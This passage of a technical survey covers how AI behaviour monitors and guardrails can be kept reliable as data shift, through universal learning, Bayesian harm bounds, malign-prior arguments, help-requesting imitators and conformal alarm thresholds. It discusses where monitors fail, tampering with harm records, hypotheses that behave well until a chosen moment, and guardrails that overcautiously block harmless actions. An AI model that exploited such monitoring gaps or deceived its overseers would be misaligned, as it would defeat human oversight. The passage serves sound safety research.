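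*Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (Blanchard, 2024) gives a method with regret of order √(dT/σ), up to logarithmic factors, for classes of VC dimension d. The method doesn't require μ to be known, and the outcomes may be arbitrary. For d = 10 and a million actions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 10,000 more errors than the best rule in the class at σ = 0.1 and 100,000 more at σ = 0.001. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) gives a more practical algorithm, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of √d.

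If μ is known, regret depends on σ only through a logarithm, according to Wu and colleagues, which would reduce the 100,000 to about 14,000. Liu and Roy (2026) prove in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* that not knowing μ also makes learning harder under logarithmic loss, which scores probability forecasts. A company would know μ only if it could describe in advance the full range of inputs its monitor will face.

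Smoothness also covers a process that switches among K distributions. Wu and colleagues show that each of the K distributions is 1/K-smooth relative to their average, so σ = 0.1 when a company deploys ten agents in turn, each with its own fixed distribution of actions. If every action comes from a different distribution, σ falls to 1/T and the regret bound exceeds T.

A method built for stationary data can fail even when the data come from only two distributions. Wu and colleagues consider a common method that works in stages and, at each stage, keeps only one of any group of rules that have agreed on all the data so far. Two monitors might agree about every command on test files but disagree about commands on customer records. A company that has seen only test files would keep one monitor and discard the other, and the one it kept may be wrong about customer records.

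### Data of any kind

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, assumes no particular kind of regularity. He asks which processes allow a learner to succeed at all, and whether one method succeeds on all of them. The inputs may come from any random process, but a fixed function determines the outcome for each input, without noise. The learner succeeds if its average error tends to zero whatever that function is. The theory therefore covers any change in the inputs but not real drift, in which the outcome for a given input changes. The command to empty a folder fits this theory only if the input also includes the folder's contents.

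Hanneke's condition applies to a learner that sees the true outcome after each prediction. For every division of the possible inputs into finitely or countably many cells, the number of cells containing at least one of the first T inputs must grow more slowly than T, with probability one.

The condition is necessary because the unknown function may treat each cell differently. If a coin toss fixes the verdict for each cell in advance, the learner cannot use earlier verdicts to predict the verdict for a new cell, so it is wrong half the time when the data first enter a cell. If one action in ten is of a kind never seen before, a million actions include 100,000 new kinds, and the monitor makes 50,000 errors on them on average. If new kinds keep arriving at that rate, its error rate never falls below 5%.

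Data can satisfy the condition even if every input is new. Scores drawn at random between 0 and 1 practically never repeat, but for any division into cells, some finite number of cells contains 99% of the probability. Once each of those cells has received a score, at most about 1% of later scores fall in new cells. The same argument works for 99.9% and so on, so the rate of new cells tends to zero.

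Learning can also succeed when the data never stop changing. Suppose a company's first AI agent performs one action, the second two, the third four, and so on, and that all the actions of one agent belong to one cell. The first million actions involve only 20 agents, so a learner that remembers the verdict on each agent makes at most 20 errors on those actions.

That learner needs to keep receiving true verdicts. A monitor trained on the first few agents and then frozen would face only unfamiliar agents, and could be wrong about all of them. Hanneke proves that a frozen predictor needs a stricter condition. As training gets longer, the long-run share of data in cells that training did not reach must tend to zero. All stationary processes satisfy this condition, but no single method for training a frozen predictor succeeds on every process that satisfies it, at least when the input space is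 a continuum. A method that keeps adjusting to new inputs after training can succeed on all of these processes, even without the true outcomes for those inputs.

For learners that do receive outcomes, Hanneke offered $5,000 for settling whether a single universal method exists and $1,000 for settling whether his necessary condition is also sufficient. Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, proved that both are true. The ordinary nearest-neighbour method is not universal, because it can copy the outcomes of a few untypical cases to endlessly many later ones. Blanchard's method deletes each past case after using it twice as a nearest neighbour. If this method fails on some process, every other method also fails on that process for at least one function.

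The guarantee has no rate of convergence, which is one drawback of allowing every possible function. But if one of 100 known monitors is perfect, the halving algorithm makes at most six mistakes, whatever process generates the data. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) posed the question of which classes of functions permit learning under every process, and *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) gives an exact combinatorial condition on the class.

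All of this assumes that losses are bounded. If they are not, the first visit to a new cell in round T may add a loss greater than T and raise the average loss by more than 1. Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke (2022), in *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses*, prove that learning is then possible only if the data take a finite number of distinct values, in which case memorizing them is enough. Many i.i.d. processes do not meet this condition, so even i.i.d. data may not be regular enough when losses are unbounded.

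### What a finite record can show

Whether the number of new cells grows more slowly than T depends only on the limit as T grows, so the first million rounds have no effect on it. After any finite record, the data could repeat one familiar input forever, which makes learning possible, or include a new kind of input in every round, which makes it impossible.

Hanneke uses these two continuations to prove that no test can identify the learnable processes, even if it only has to be right eventually. For any proposed test, Hanneke constructs a process that repeats one input until the test is more likely than not to answer "learnable", then supplies a new input every round until the test is more likely than not to answer "unlearnable", and keeps alternating in this way. Either one of these stretches never ends, and the test remains at least as likely to be wrong as right, or the test keeps changing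 its answer forever. Hanneke concludes that the possibility of learning is an assumption, not a testable hypothesis.

As an exception, every process is learnable by memorizing when the number of possible inputs is finite. This has little practical value because a finite set of inputs can still be too large to memorize. For example, there are more than 10^143 texts of 100 characters over an alphabet of 27 symbols.

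A company can still measure how often its monitor has encountered new kinds of action, given a particular way of classifying them. A rate of 10% after a million actions would be good reason to distrust the monitor. A rate near zero is reassuring about the past, but extending it to next month requires an assumption that the record can't justify. It is impossible to confirm even that data are i.i.d. Hanneke notes that no test can tell whether data are being drawn afresh from a continuous distribution or read from a fixed list that somebody drew from it in advance.

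Refuting an assumption is easier, at least when the assumption limits what can happen in a finite time.

| Assumption | What it buys | What finite data can show |
|---|---|---|
| I.i.d. | An error chance of order d/T on the next case, if the true rule is in a class of VC dimension d | Can refute it, since a strong trend would be very unlikely; cannot confirm it |
| Stationary and ergodic | Forecast error that vanishes on average, but not at every time | Can rarely refute it, since a trend may belong to a cycle longer than the record; cannot confirm it |
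| Markov chain of finite order | Forecast error that vanishes at every time in the limit | Can do neither reliably, since a longer memory may always be at work |
| Drift of at most Δ per round | An error of order Δ^(1/3) at each time, in the example above | Can refute it if a past change was clearly too fast; can support it only for the past |
| σ-smooth | Regret of order √(dT/σ) | Can refute it for a stated μ and σ; if both are open, every record fits with σ = 1/T |
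| New cells grow more slowly than T | Average error that vanishes for any fixed rule, with no rate | Can neither refute nor confirm it |

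## Can a Bayesian predictor bound the risk of harm when conditions change?

A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses about how the data arise and gives each one a prior probability. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior. The predictor's forecast is the average of the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by the posterior. This method is the exponential-weights algorithm with logarithmic loss and a learning rate of 1.

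The data need not be stationary, because each hypothesis can describe the whole sequence, including any changes. One hypothesis about the monitor's million actions might be that one in 1,000 is harmful throughout. Another might be that the rate rises to one in 50 at action 500,000, when the company installs a new AI agent. The data would be nonstationary under the second hypothesis, but that hypothesis never changes, so evidence can accumulate for it as for any other.

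The guarantees instead assume that the true description of the sequence is on the list and has a positive prior probability. The list can be infinite, but it must be countable, since no prior can give a positive probability to each of uncountably many hypotheses. The guarantees do not contradict Bailey's impossibility result for stationary ergodic data because the machine in the counterexample can have uncountably many different output patterns, so any prior must leave some of them out.

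### How much error remains?

Suppose that every outcome is 0 or 1 and that the true hypothesis has prior probability w. The predictor's probability for any sequence is a weighted average over all the hypotheses, so it is at least w times the true probability. The predictor's total logarithmic loss can therefore exceed that of the true hypothesis by at most ln(1/w). In each round, the squared difference between the predicted and the true probability of a 1 is at most half the expected excess loss. Adding up the rounds gives

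expected total squared error ≤ ln(1/w) / 2,

however long the run lasts.

Ray Solomonoff's prediction method, which dates from around 1960, uses every process that a computer program can generate as a hypothesis. Each hypothesis has a prior of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. The cap on total squared error becomes K·ln 2/2, apart from a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives twice this figure because it counts the error on both possible outcomes.

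For a process with a program of 10,000 bits, the cap is about 3,466. An error of 0.5 in a probability adds 0.25 to the total, so the cap allows about 13,900 errors of that size on average. For the monitor, that is nearly 14 hours of actions, which may be consecutive and come at any point in the run. One more change in the data raises the cap only slightly. Specifying which of a million actions the change starts at takes about 20 bits, which adds about 7 to the cap, and describing the new conditions takes some more bits.

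The cap applies to errors in the probabilities, not to wrong predictions, since even a predictor with perfect probabilities is wrong about half of all coin tosses. Also, no program can compute the forecasts of Solomonoff's method exactly.

Real data may only partly follow a pattern. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) consider sequences in which a program determines some of the bits, for example by making every second bit repeat the one before it. Solomonoff induction's error on those bits still tends to zero, a result they credit to Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, but the cap on the total squared error now grows exponentially with the program's length.

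These results concern the next outcome, but the harm from an action may appear only months later. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a predictor's probabilities for the entire future can also converge to the true ones, a result called merging of opinions. Their theorem, as *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents it, requires that any event with a predicted probability of zero also have a true probability of zero, a condition called absolute continuity. The largest gap between the predicted and true probabilities of any future event then tends to zero, with probability one. A predictor meets this condition if it gives the true hypothesis a positive prior probability.

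*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging. Suppose a predictor treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely. If the coin is fair, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss approaches 50%. But the predictor assigns zero probability to the long-run share of heads being exactly 50%, which is certain for a fair coin, and no number of tosses will correct this forecast. Even when opinions do merge, the theorem does not bound how long they take to become close.

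### A bound from the most cautious plausible theory

A guardrail is a program that blocks an action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* how a guardrail could bound that probability when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well, one of which is correct. If the correct member is in a minority that predicts harm, a majority vote would approve the action. Following whichever member predicts the most harm would be safe, but in practice some theories are much less plausible than others. They therefore look for the theory that predicts the most harm among those that are still plausible.

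With i.i.d. data, the posterior probability of the true theory tends to 1 if the list is countable, all the theories differ, and the true one has a positive prior. From some point on, the true theory therefore has a higher posterior than any other. The guardrail selects the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted probability of harm. If it selects a theory other than the true one after that point, the selected theory has a lower posterior but at least as large a product, so it must predict a higher probability of harm. The selected theory's prediction is therefore an upper bound on the true probability of harm. The proof does not show when that point arrives, so the guarantee is asymptotic.

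Without the i.i.d. assumption, the true theory may never overtake its rivals. Bengio and colleagues give an example with two theories, which might start with equal probabilities. Under the true theory, the first observation has, say, a 5% chance of being a 1, while under the rival it is certain to be a 1. Under both, every later observation is a fair coin toss. If the first observation is a 1, the posterior of the true theory falls from 50% to about 4.8% and stays there forever. If the theories disagreed about the harm from an untried action, more coin tosses would not show which one is right.

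Still, there is a limit to how far the posterior of the true theory is likely to fall. Let W be 1 divided by that posterior. Each new observation z multiplies W by

(predicted probability of z) / (true probability of z).

To average this ratio, we weight each z by its true probability. The true probabilities cancel, leaving the predicted probabilities, which add up to at most 1. W therefore does not grow on average, so it is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. Ville's inequality also underlies the test martingales that statisticians use to detect change.

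The guardrail uses this floor to select plausible theories. It ranks theories by posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory remains in this set throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. While it remains there, the true probability of harm is no greater than the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set. This bound applies to every action at every moment, even when conditions change, provided the true theory describes those changes.

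Suppose there are 1,024 theories with equal priors, and δ = 0.05. Then α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Every theory is in the set at the start, so the guardrail blocks any action whose probability of harm is too high under even one of them. Once one theory has nearly all the posterior probability, another drops out when the data are about 20,000 times as probable under the first theory as under the second. If each observation is on average 1% more probable under the first, this takes about 1,000 observations.

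A rival hypothesis is never ruled out if it agrees with the leading one about everything observed. If it predicts that an untried, harmless action would be deadly, the guardrail blocks that action forever. Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour.

Unlike a regret bound, this bound applies to each moment, but small risks still add up. If the risk is one in 10,000 for each of the monitor's 8,000 irreversible actions, the chance of at least one harm may be as high as 55%, plus up to 5% for the possibility that the true theory drops out of the set.

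### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a bandit problem in which the most rewarding options are also the most dangerous. An agent chooses among 10 options, called arms, for up to 25 steps. Each arm has ten visible features, each either 0 or 1, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features count. An arm's average reward is the number of counted features that equal 1. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all start with equal probability. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is about the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. The agent favours arms that it expects to give high rewards, so its choices shift as it learns and the data are not i.i.d.

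The researchers averaged deaths and rewards over 10,000 episodes. One guardrail used the true theory, which no real guardrail could do. It prevented nearly all deaths when the limit on the probability of harm was strict, but not when the limit was 10% per step. A 10% risk at each step gives a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 steps. A guardrail that used the posterior average allowed no deaths under strict limits but many under loose ones, and rewards were generally lower than with the true theory.

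The results for the cautious guardrail depended heavily on α. With α near 1, it rarely blocked an action, so the agent died often. The agent also earned more reward, except under the loosest limit, where early deaths began to reduce it. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, and both deaths and rewards were low. At intermediate values, it performed much like the posterior average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

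The theorem covers only the cautious end of this range. It guarantees nothing once α reaches 1/1,024, so the settings that allowed a reasonable reward probably had no guarantee. In a separate test with randomly chosen arms and large values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem requires. But it usually underestimated the risk of arms whose true probability of harm was 50%, so its overestimates were mostly for less dangerous arms. The conditions were also favourable, since the true theory was always on the list and a computer can calculate the posterior over 1,024 theories exactly.

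### If the true theory is missing or improbable

Outside such experiments, the true theory may not be among those considered. Suppose that half of all actions of a certain kind are harmful, but the only theories available put the share at 60% or 40%. Each harmful action multiplies the odds of the 60% theory against the 40% theory by 1.5, and each harmless one divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of these odds is a random walk, and Bengio and colleagues show that in such cases the posterior never settles but swings infinitely often between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

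The harm bound fails during some of these swings. With α = 0.00005, the 60% theory drops out of the set whenever harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 25, which has about an even chance of happening within 1,400 actions. The guardrail then bounds the risk at 40%, but the true risk is 50%.

A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it leaves less prior probability for each. This affects the harm bound much more than the forecasts, because the cap on the forecasts' total squared error depends only on the logarithm of the prior. If the true theory has a prior of 2^(−10,000), α must be below 10^(−3,011). A rival theory with the same prior and a 1% disadvantage per observation then stays in the set for about 700,000 observations instead of 1,000.

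Small priors also magnify approximation errors. A neural network trained on sequences from many different environments can at best approximate the Bayesian forecast. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, measure the approximation error by η, the network's excess total logarithmic loss in bits, averaged over the environments. The network's extra squared error is at most of order η on average, but it can be of order η/w in a single environment with prior w.

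Their proof uses a run of events that is very rare in training. If the run has a probability of one in a million, a network could replace the 10,000 forecasts after it with 50–50 guesses and add at most 0.01 bits to its average loss. In an environment where the run always occurs, the monitor would guess at random for ten hours. A change in conditions may well begin with events that were this rare in training, and a good average score would not reveal the weakness.

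Developers can reduce the problem by training on more data from rare environments. If a family of environments makes up a share λ of the training data, Li and Teng's bound on the extra error in those environments is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ. For η = 0.01, raising λ from one in a million to 1% reduces the second term from 10,000 to 1. But developers must know which environments to include, just as they must think of the right experts when they rely on low regret.

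### Records of harm

The data may also be wrong about harm. Under one theory, a report of harm appears whenever harm occurs; under another, it appears whenever somebody records harm. As long as the records are correct, the two theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their posteriors doesn't change. If the records are wrong, the data match the second theory, and the first loses probability, perhaps sharply.

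Bengio and colleagues reply that, for small enough α, both theories are very likely to remain in the set until the first failure. If the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This protects the records only if the guardrail detects that attempt, because the theory it depends on may drop out of the set afterwards.

### Hypotheses that predict well until a chosen moment

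A list of all computable processes includes hypotheses that match the truth for the first 700,000 actions and then diverge. Data from those actions cannot distinguish them from the truth. Such a hypothesis usually has a lower prior, because its program must specify when to diverge and what to predict afterwards.

Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that Solomonoff's prior may nevertheless give a lot of weight to hypotheses of this kind. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) restates the argument. Short programs can simulate whole universes, and some of those universes will contain intelligent beings with preferences. If the beings realize that somebody is using their universe to make predictions, they have a reason to alter its output. They could supply accurate predictions until an important decision and then try to influence that decision.

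Solomonoff's cap on total error offers only partial protection. A hypothesis loses posterior probability when it makes a bad forecast and the outcome is observed, so it cannot cause errors indefinitely. But a cap of 3,466 still allows an error on the most important decision. If the outcome of that decision is never observed, the bad forecast does not lower the hypothesis's probability.

Critics doubt that the beings could carry out this plan. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument?* points out that Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program could not use it or simulate anybody who does. A commenter on that post replies that the beings would need only a more efficient algorithm than the predictor's, and that algorithms for the same task often differ greatly in efficiency.

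Cole Wyeth used to think that a sound predictor should take such beings into account if they are probable. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), he finds the argument partly persuasive because Solomonoff's method does not account for the predictor being part of the world. Commenters on the post object that nobody has formalized the argument and that real systems would use approximations. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi thinks that the argument does not depend much on Solomonoff's method. If so, a different prior might not avoid the problem.

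Another response is to design the system so that no single hypothesis can cause an action. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) does this for a system that imitates a demonstrator, such as a human expert, whose behaviour may change over time. The system keeps the most probable models of the demonstrator, using the same α rule as the guardrail. The probability that it takes a given action is the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to that action. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose. While the true model is in the set, the system is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. A model that diverges at a chosen moment can only make the system ask for help more often, and the demonstrator's answers then count as evidence against that model.

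Cohen and colleagues prove that requests for help become rarer over time and that events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. They also simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models to choose from. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

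The theorems guarantee far less than this. For 1,024 equally probable models, two possible actions and α = 0.05/1,024, the bound on the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about 4 × 10^17, which would allow a request at each of a million steps. Over those steps, the bound on the probability of an unlikely event is below 100% only if the demonstrator would cause that event with a probability of less than about e^(−7,500,000,000). Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that in many settings the true model will not be on the list, and that choosing α requires an estimate of the true model's prior probability.

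### LawZero's safety case

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads, wants to use a Bayesian predictor called Scientist AI as a guardrail for other AI systems. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out its safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose training a network to approximate the posterior over statements about the world, using data that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Training would never reward the network for the consequences of its answers, which removes one reason for it to develop goals of its own. The guardrail would withhold an answer if the predictor estimated that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. That estimate approximates the posterior average, which prevented deaths in the bandit experiment only under strict limits.

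The central theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound multiplies two numbers, the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins and the factor by which training may increase that share. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training would not reward it for doing so. They support this with plausibility arguments rather than measurements. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee".

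The theorem addresses goals that arise inside the predictor and gives little assurance about new conditions in the world. It defines harm by the posterior, not by the true probabilities. More computing power can bring the network closer to the posterior but cannot correct errors in the posterior itself. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. They also exclude from the safety case honest, uncoordinated mistakes that result from a lack of data or computing power. If an honest monitor approved one irreversible command because its data contained nothing like the new conditions, the safety case would not cover the error.

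## Can a monitor's error rate be held at a target while the data shift?

A Bayesian predictor can bound the risk of harm only if the true theory is among its hypotheses. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for adding error margins to an existing predictor, needs no list of hypotheses. It gives a prediction set, a range or list of possible outcomes, instead of a single answer. The designer chooses the coverage, meaning how often the set should contain the true outcome.

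### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a model forecasts how many minutes an AI agent will need for a task, and a company wants a range that contains the true time in 90% of cases. Split conformal prediction works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 past tasks that played no part in training the model. These form the calibration set.
2. Compute the model's error on each one, in minutes, and sort the errors.
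3. Take the 90th smallest error, say 12 minutes.
4. For the next task, give the model's forecast plus or minus 12 minutes.

If the 99 tasks and the new one are exchangeable and no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. So the probability is exactly 90% that it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error. This holds no matter how bad the model is, although a bad model produces wide ranges.

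The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. For i.i.d. data, *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) cites a bound on the expected gap between a particular set's coverage and the target. The bound is about six percentage points with 99 past cases and half a point with 10,000.

The guarantee no longer holds once the data stop being exchangeable. If the company starts giving the agent harder tasks and the model's errors double, a 12-minute margin is too small, and the method cannot correct it.

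### Correcting the level after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference, the method behind the stock-market forecaster of Gibbs and Candès, adds such a correction. It replaces the fixed miss rate α with a working level α_t. In round t, the margin is the error that a share 1 − α_t of recent errors do not exceed, so a lower level gives a wider range. When the outcome arrives, err_t is 1 if the range missed it and 0 otherwise, and the level changes to

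α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes offset one miss.

The proof of the coverage guarantee has two steps. The first shows that the level stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Below 0, the method gives the full range of possible outcomes, which cannot miss, so the level rises. Above 1, it gives the empty set, which must miss, so the level falls. The second step adds up the updates. All the intermediate levels cancel, and if M is the number of misses in the first T rounds,

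M − αT = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / γ.

Since α_{T+1} is between −γ and 1 + γ, dividing by T gives the bound quoted earlier, which puts the miss rate within 181/T of the target for these settings.

The equation limits dangerous errors more tightly than this symmetric bound does. The number of misses can exceed the target by at most (0.1 + 0.005)/0.005 = 21, though it can fall short by up to 181. After 1,000 rounds, the miss rate is therefore at most 12.1%, whereas the symmetric bound alone would allow 28.1%.

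The same cancellation applies to any stretch of the run, so the excess in that stretch is at most (1 + 2γ)/γ = 202 misses. A forecaster that makes 1,000 predictions an hour can therefore miss at most 302 times in any hour, while the square-root cap on a monitor's total errors allowed 1,000.

### Correct coverage without information

A forecaster can meet a coverage target, such as 90%, without looking at the data. In every ten rounds, it predicts the full range nine times and the empty set once. For the agent's tasks, this means predicting nine times that the task will take some amount of time and once that it will take none of the possible amounts. Coverage is exactly 90%, but the predictions are useless for estimating how long a task will take.

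The proof for adaptive conformal inference relies on these two uninformative answers to keep the level within limits. The bound tightens as the method relies on them more. With γ = 1, the bound falls to 1.9/T, or 0.19 percentage points after 1,000 rounds. But a single miss at a level of 0.1 lowers the level to −0.8, and the method gives the full range for the next eight rounds.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) propose a stricter measure in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*. They add up the absolute gap in each round between the target and the probability of coverage given all past data, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. The uninformative forecaster is off by 10 points in nine rounds and by 90 points in the tenth, so its average gap is 18 points even though its average coverage equals the target.

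A milder form of this problem might affect adaptive conformal inference in ordinary use. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2023) discusses a criticism by Bastani and colleagues that the method may never learn the right level. Its level could swing between too high and too low, so that the error rate meets the target only because these deviations cancel out.

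### Coverage closer to each moment

The best step size γ depends on how fast the data change, which is unknown in advance. Gibbs and Candès (2023) therefore run several copies of the method with different step sizes and treat them as experts in a variant of the fixed-share algorithm, which gives recent performance the most weight. They use the pinball loss, which for a 90% target penalizes a level that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. They prove that regret is small on every interval of a chosen length, and they bound the error in local coverage in terms of how fast the ideal level moves. The method adapted well on stock volatility and COVID-19 case counts, and Gibbs and Candès found no sign of the swings that Bastani and colleagues had warned about. However, Gui and colleagues point out that low pinball regret does not guarantee coverage without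 further conditions.

Another approach is to reduce the step size over time. With constant steps, the threshold keeps moving even if the data are i.i.d., when the right threshold never changes. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates showed in 2024 that steps proportional to t^(β−1), with β between 0 and 1/2, make the threshold converge to the right value on i.i.d. data under mild conditions. On arbitrary data, the long-run coverage error still shrinks like T^(−β).

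Small steps make the threshold slow to adjust if the data change late in the run. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, β = 0.4, the step in round t is t^(−0.6), and a change requires the threshold to rise by 0.1. That rise takes about seven misses in a row around round 1,000, but about 440 around round 1,000,000.

Liang and colleagues instead divide time into rounds, each three times as long as the last, and hold the threshold fixed within each round unless they detect a change. They set each round's threshold using data from the previous round. After every outcome, they check all recent stretches of the current round and start again if the number of misses in any stretch is too far from the target. They check stretches with different starting points because too many misses in one period can cancel out too few in another.

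If the data change abruptly N times in T rounds, the coverage gaps sum to order √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors. For ten changes in a million rounds, the average gap is about 0.3 percentage points, ignoring constants and logarithms. For gradual change, the bound contains the same V^(1/3)T^(2/3) term as the dynamic regret bounds, but here V is the total movement of the score distribution. No method that sets its thresholds from past scores can improve on these orders.

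The guarantee requires independent data and scores from a separately trained model. Its constants are also large. If every prediction began to miss at round 500,000 of an otherwise stable run, the method would need about 9,900 misses to declare a change at the theorem's detection threshold. With a lower threshold, the method would detect the change sooner, but the theorem would not apply.

Retraining the forecaster adds another delay, because the calibration set still contains errors made by older versions of the model. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, recompute all the recent errors with the current model whenever an outcome arrives. This is practical only for certain models, such as kernel ridge regression, where a formula gives the new errors without refitting. In their tests, the prediction ranges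 were up to about 30% narrower than those of existing methods, with coverage close to the target.

### The price of a strict target

Holding long-run coverage very close to the target can make the ranges worse. If a perfect forecaster had exactly a 10% chance of missing in every round, its miss count over a million rounds would vary around 100,000 with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000,000) = 300. Adaptive conformal inference with the settings above allows at most 21 misses too many and 181 too few, so it has to suppress ordinary chance variation, which it can do only by making its ranges too wide or too narrow.

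Gui and colleagues determine when such a requirement becomes costly. They require the coverage error after T rounds to stay below κT^(−β) on every possible sequence, where κ is a constant. They then ask how often, on i.i.d. data, the forecaster must hit where an exactly calibrated one would miss, or the reverse. The smallest achievable number of such disagreements, in the worst case over i.i.d. distributions, is of order

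T^max{1/2, β}.

Up to β = 1/2, the requirement does not affect this order, since learning the right threshold from data already adds a term of order √T. Beyond 1/2, the requirement determines the order. With κ = 0.5 and a million rounds, β = 0.3 allows the miss count to be off by about 7,900, which almost never happens by chance alone. β = 0.7 allows only about 32, roughly a tenth of the miss count's standard deviation, so the forecaster must intervene repeatedly.

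A simple method achieves the optimal order for the number of disagreements. It uses split conformal prediction and switches to the full or the empty set only when the next outcome could otherwise break the limit. Adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps meets the same kind of limit but disagrees in more rounds, on the order of T^((1+β)/2). At β = 1/2 and a million rounds, that is about 32,000 disagreements, compared with 1,000 for the simple method, ignoring constants. Simulations of 250,000 rounds, repeated 500 times, gave results consistent with these rates.

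These limits still allow slightly more misses than the target. Liu (2026), in *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction*, allows no excess at any point. At a 10% target, the number of misses after t rounds may never exceed t/10, so each of the first nine prediction sets must include every possible outcome. Liu gives the example of an inspector who gains the resources to correct one overlooked fault for every ten parts and cannot use those resources in advance.

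Even with i.i.d. data from a known distribution, this rule increases the total size of the sets. The smallest possible excess is of order log T if it is measured at one date known in advance, T^(1/3) if the expected excess must be low at every date, and √T if it is measured at the worst date, chosen in hindsight. The rule does not control misses over a recent window. A forecaster with no misses in its first 10,000 rounds may miss in each of the next 1,000 without breaking the rule. Adaptive conformal inference would prevent such a run of misses, although it may exceed the overall target by a few misses.

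### Which labels an alarm threshold needs

A behaviour monitor typically gives each action a suspicion score and flags actions that score above a threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among 99 harmless actions, a new harmless action exchangeable with them has a 1% chance of scoring above it. This threshold controls the false-positive rate, the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags.

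The company can hold that rate at 1% while the data shift by adjusting the threshold after each harmless action. It raises the threshold by 0.99γ if the monitor flagged the action and lowers it by 0.01γ if not. The earlier proof still applies, except that T is now the number of harmless actions.

The company therefore needs true verdicts on actions that the monitor did not flag. If reviewers examine only flagged actions, every harmless one they find raises the threshold and nothing lowers it. Reviewing a random sample of all actions avoids this problem, and since most actions are harmless, even a small sample provides many useful verdicts.

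Controlling missed harm is much harder. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a detector of unusual cases. Reviewers label every case it flags, and each unflagged case has a small probability p of being labeled too. These labels give an unbiased estimate of the share of unusual cases that pass as normal. The paper calls this share the false-positive rate, but for a monitor it corresponds to the miss rate.

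Suppose 1,000 of the million actions in the example are harmful and the monitor misses 100 of them. With p = 1%, reviewers check nearly 10,000 unflagged actions and find one missed harmful action on average. The estimate is unbiased but very noisy. A follow-up, *ASAT* (2025), guarantees control throughout deployment, but it assumes expert labels and an unchanging distribution of unusual cases. It suggests restarting the method whenever a separate test detects a change.

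### How late the labels may come

Verdicts on actions may take hours or days to arrive. El Halabi and Brandt show in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) that when outcomes arrive τ rounds late, the natural version of the update splits into τ separate sequences. With τ = 5, rounds 1, 6 and 11 share one level, and rounds 2, 7 and 12 share another. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) uses the same construction for a method that has to request its labels.

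The original bound applies to each sequence separately, so the permitted number of excess misses grows by a factor of τ. At 1,000 predictions an hour, a one-hour delay raises that number from 21 to 21,000, which could add up to 2.1 percentage points to the miss rate over a million predictions.

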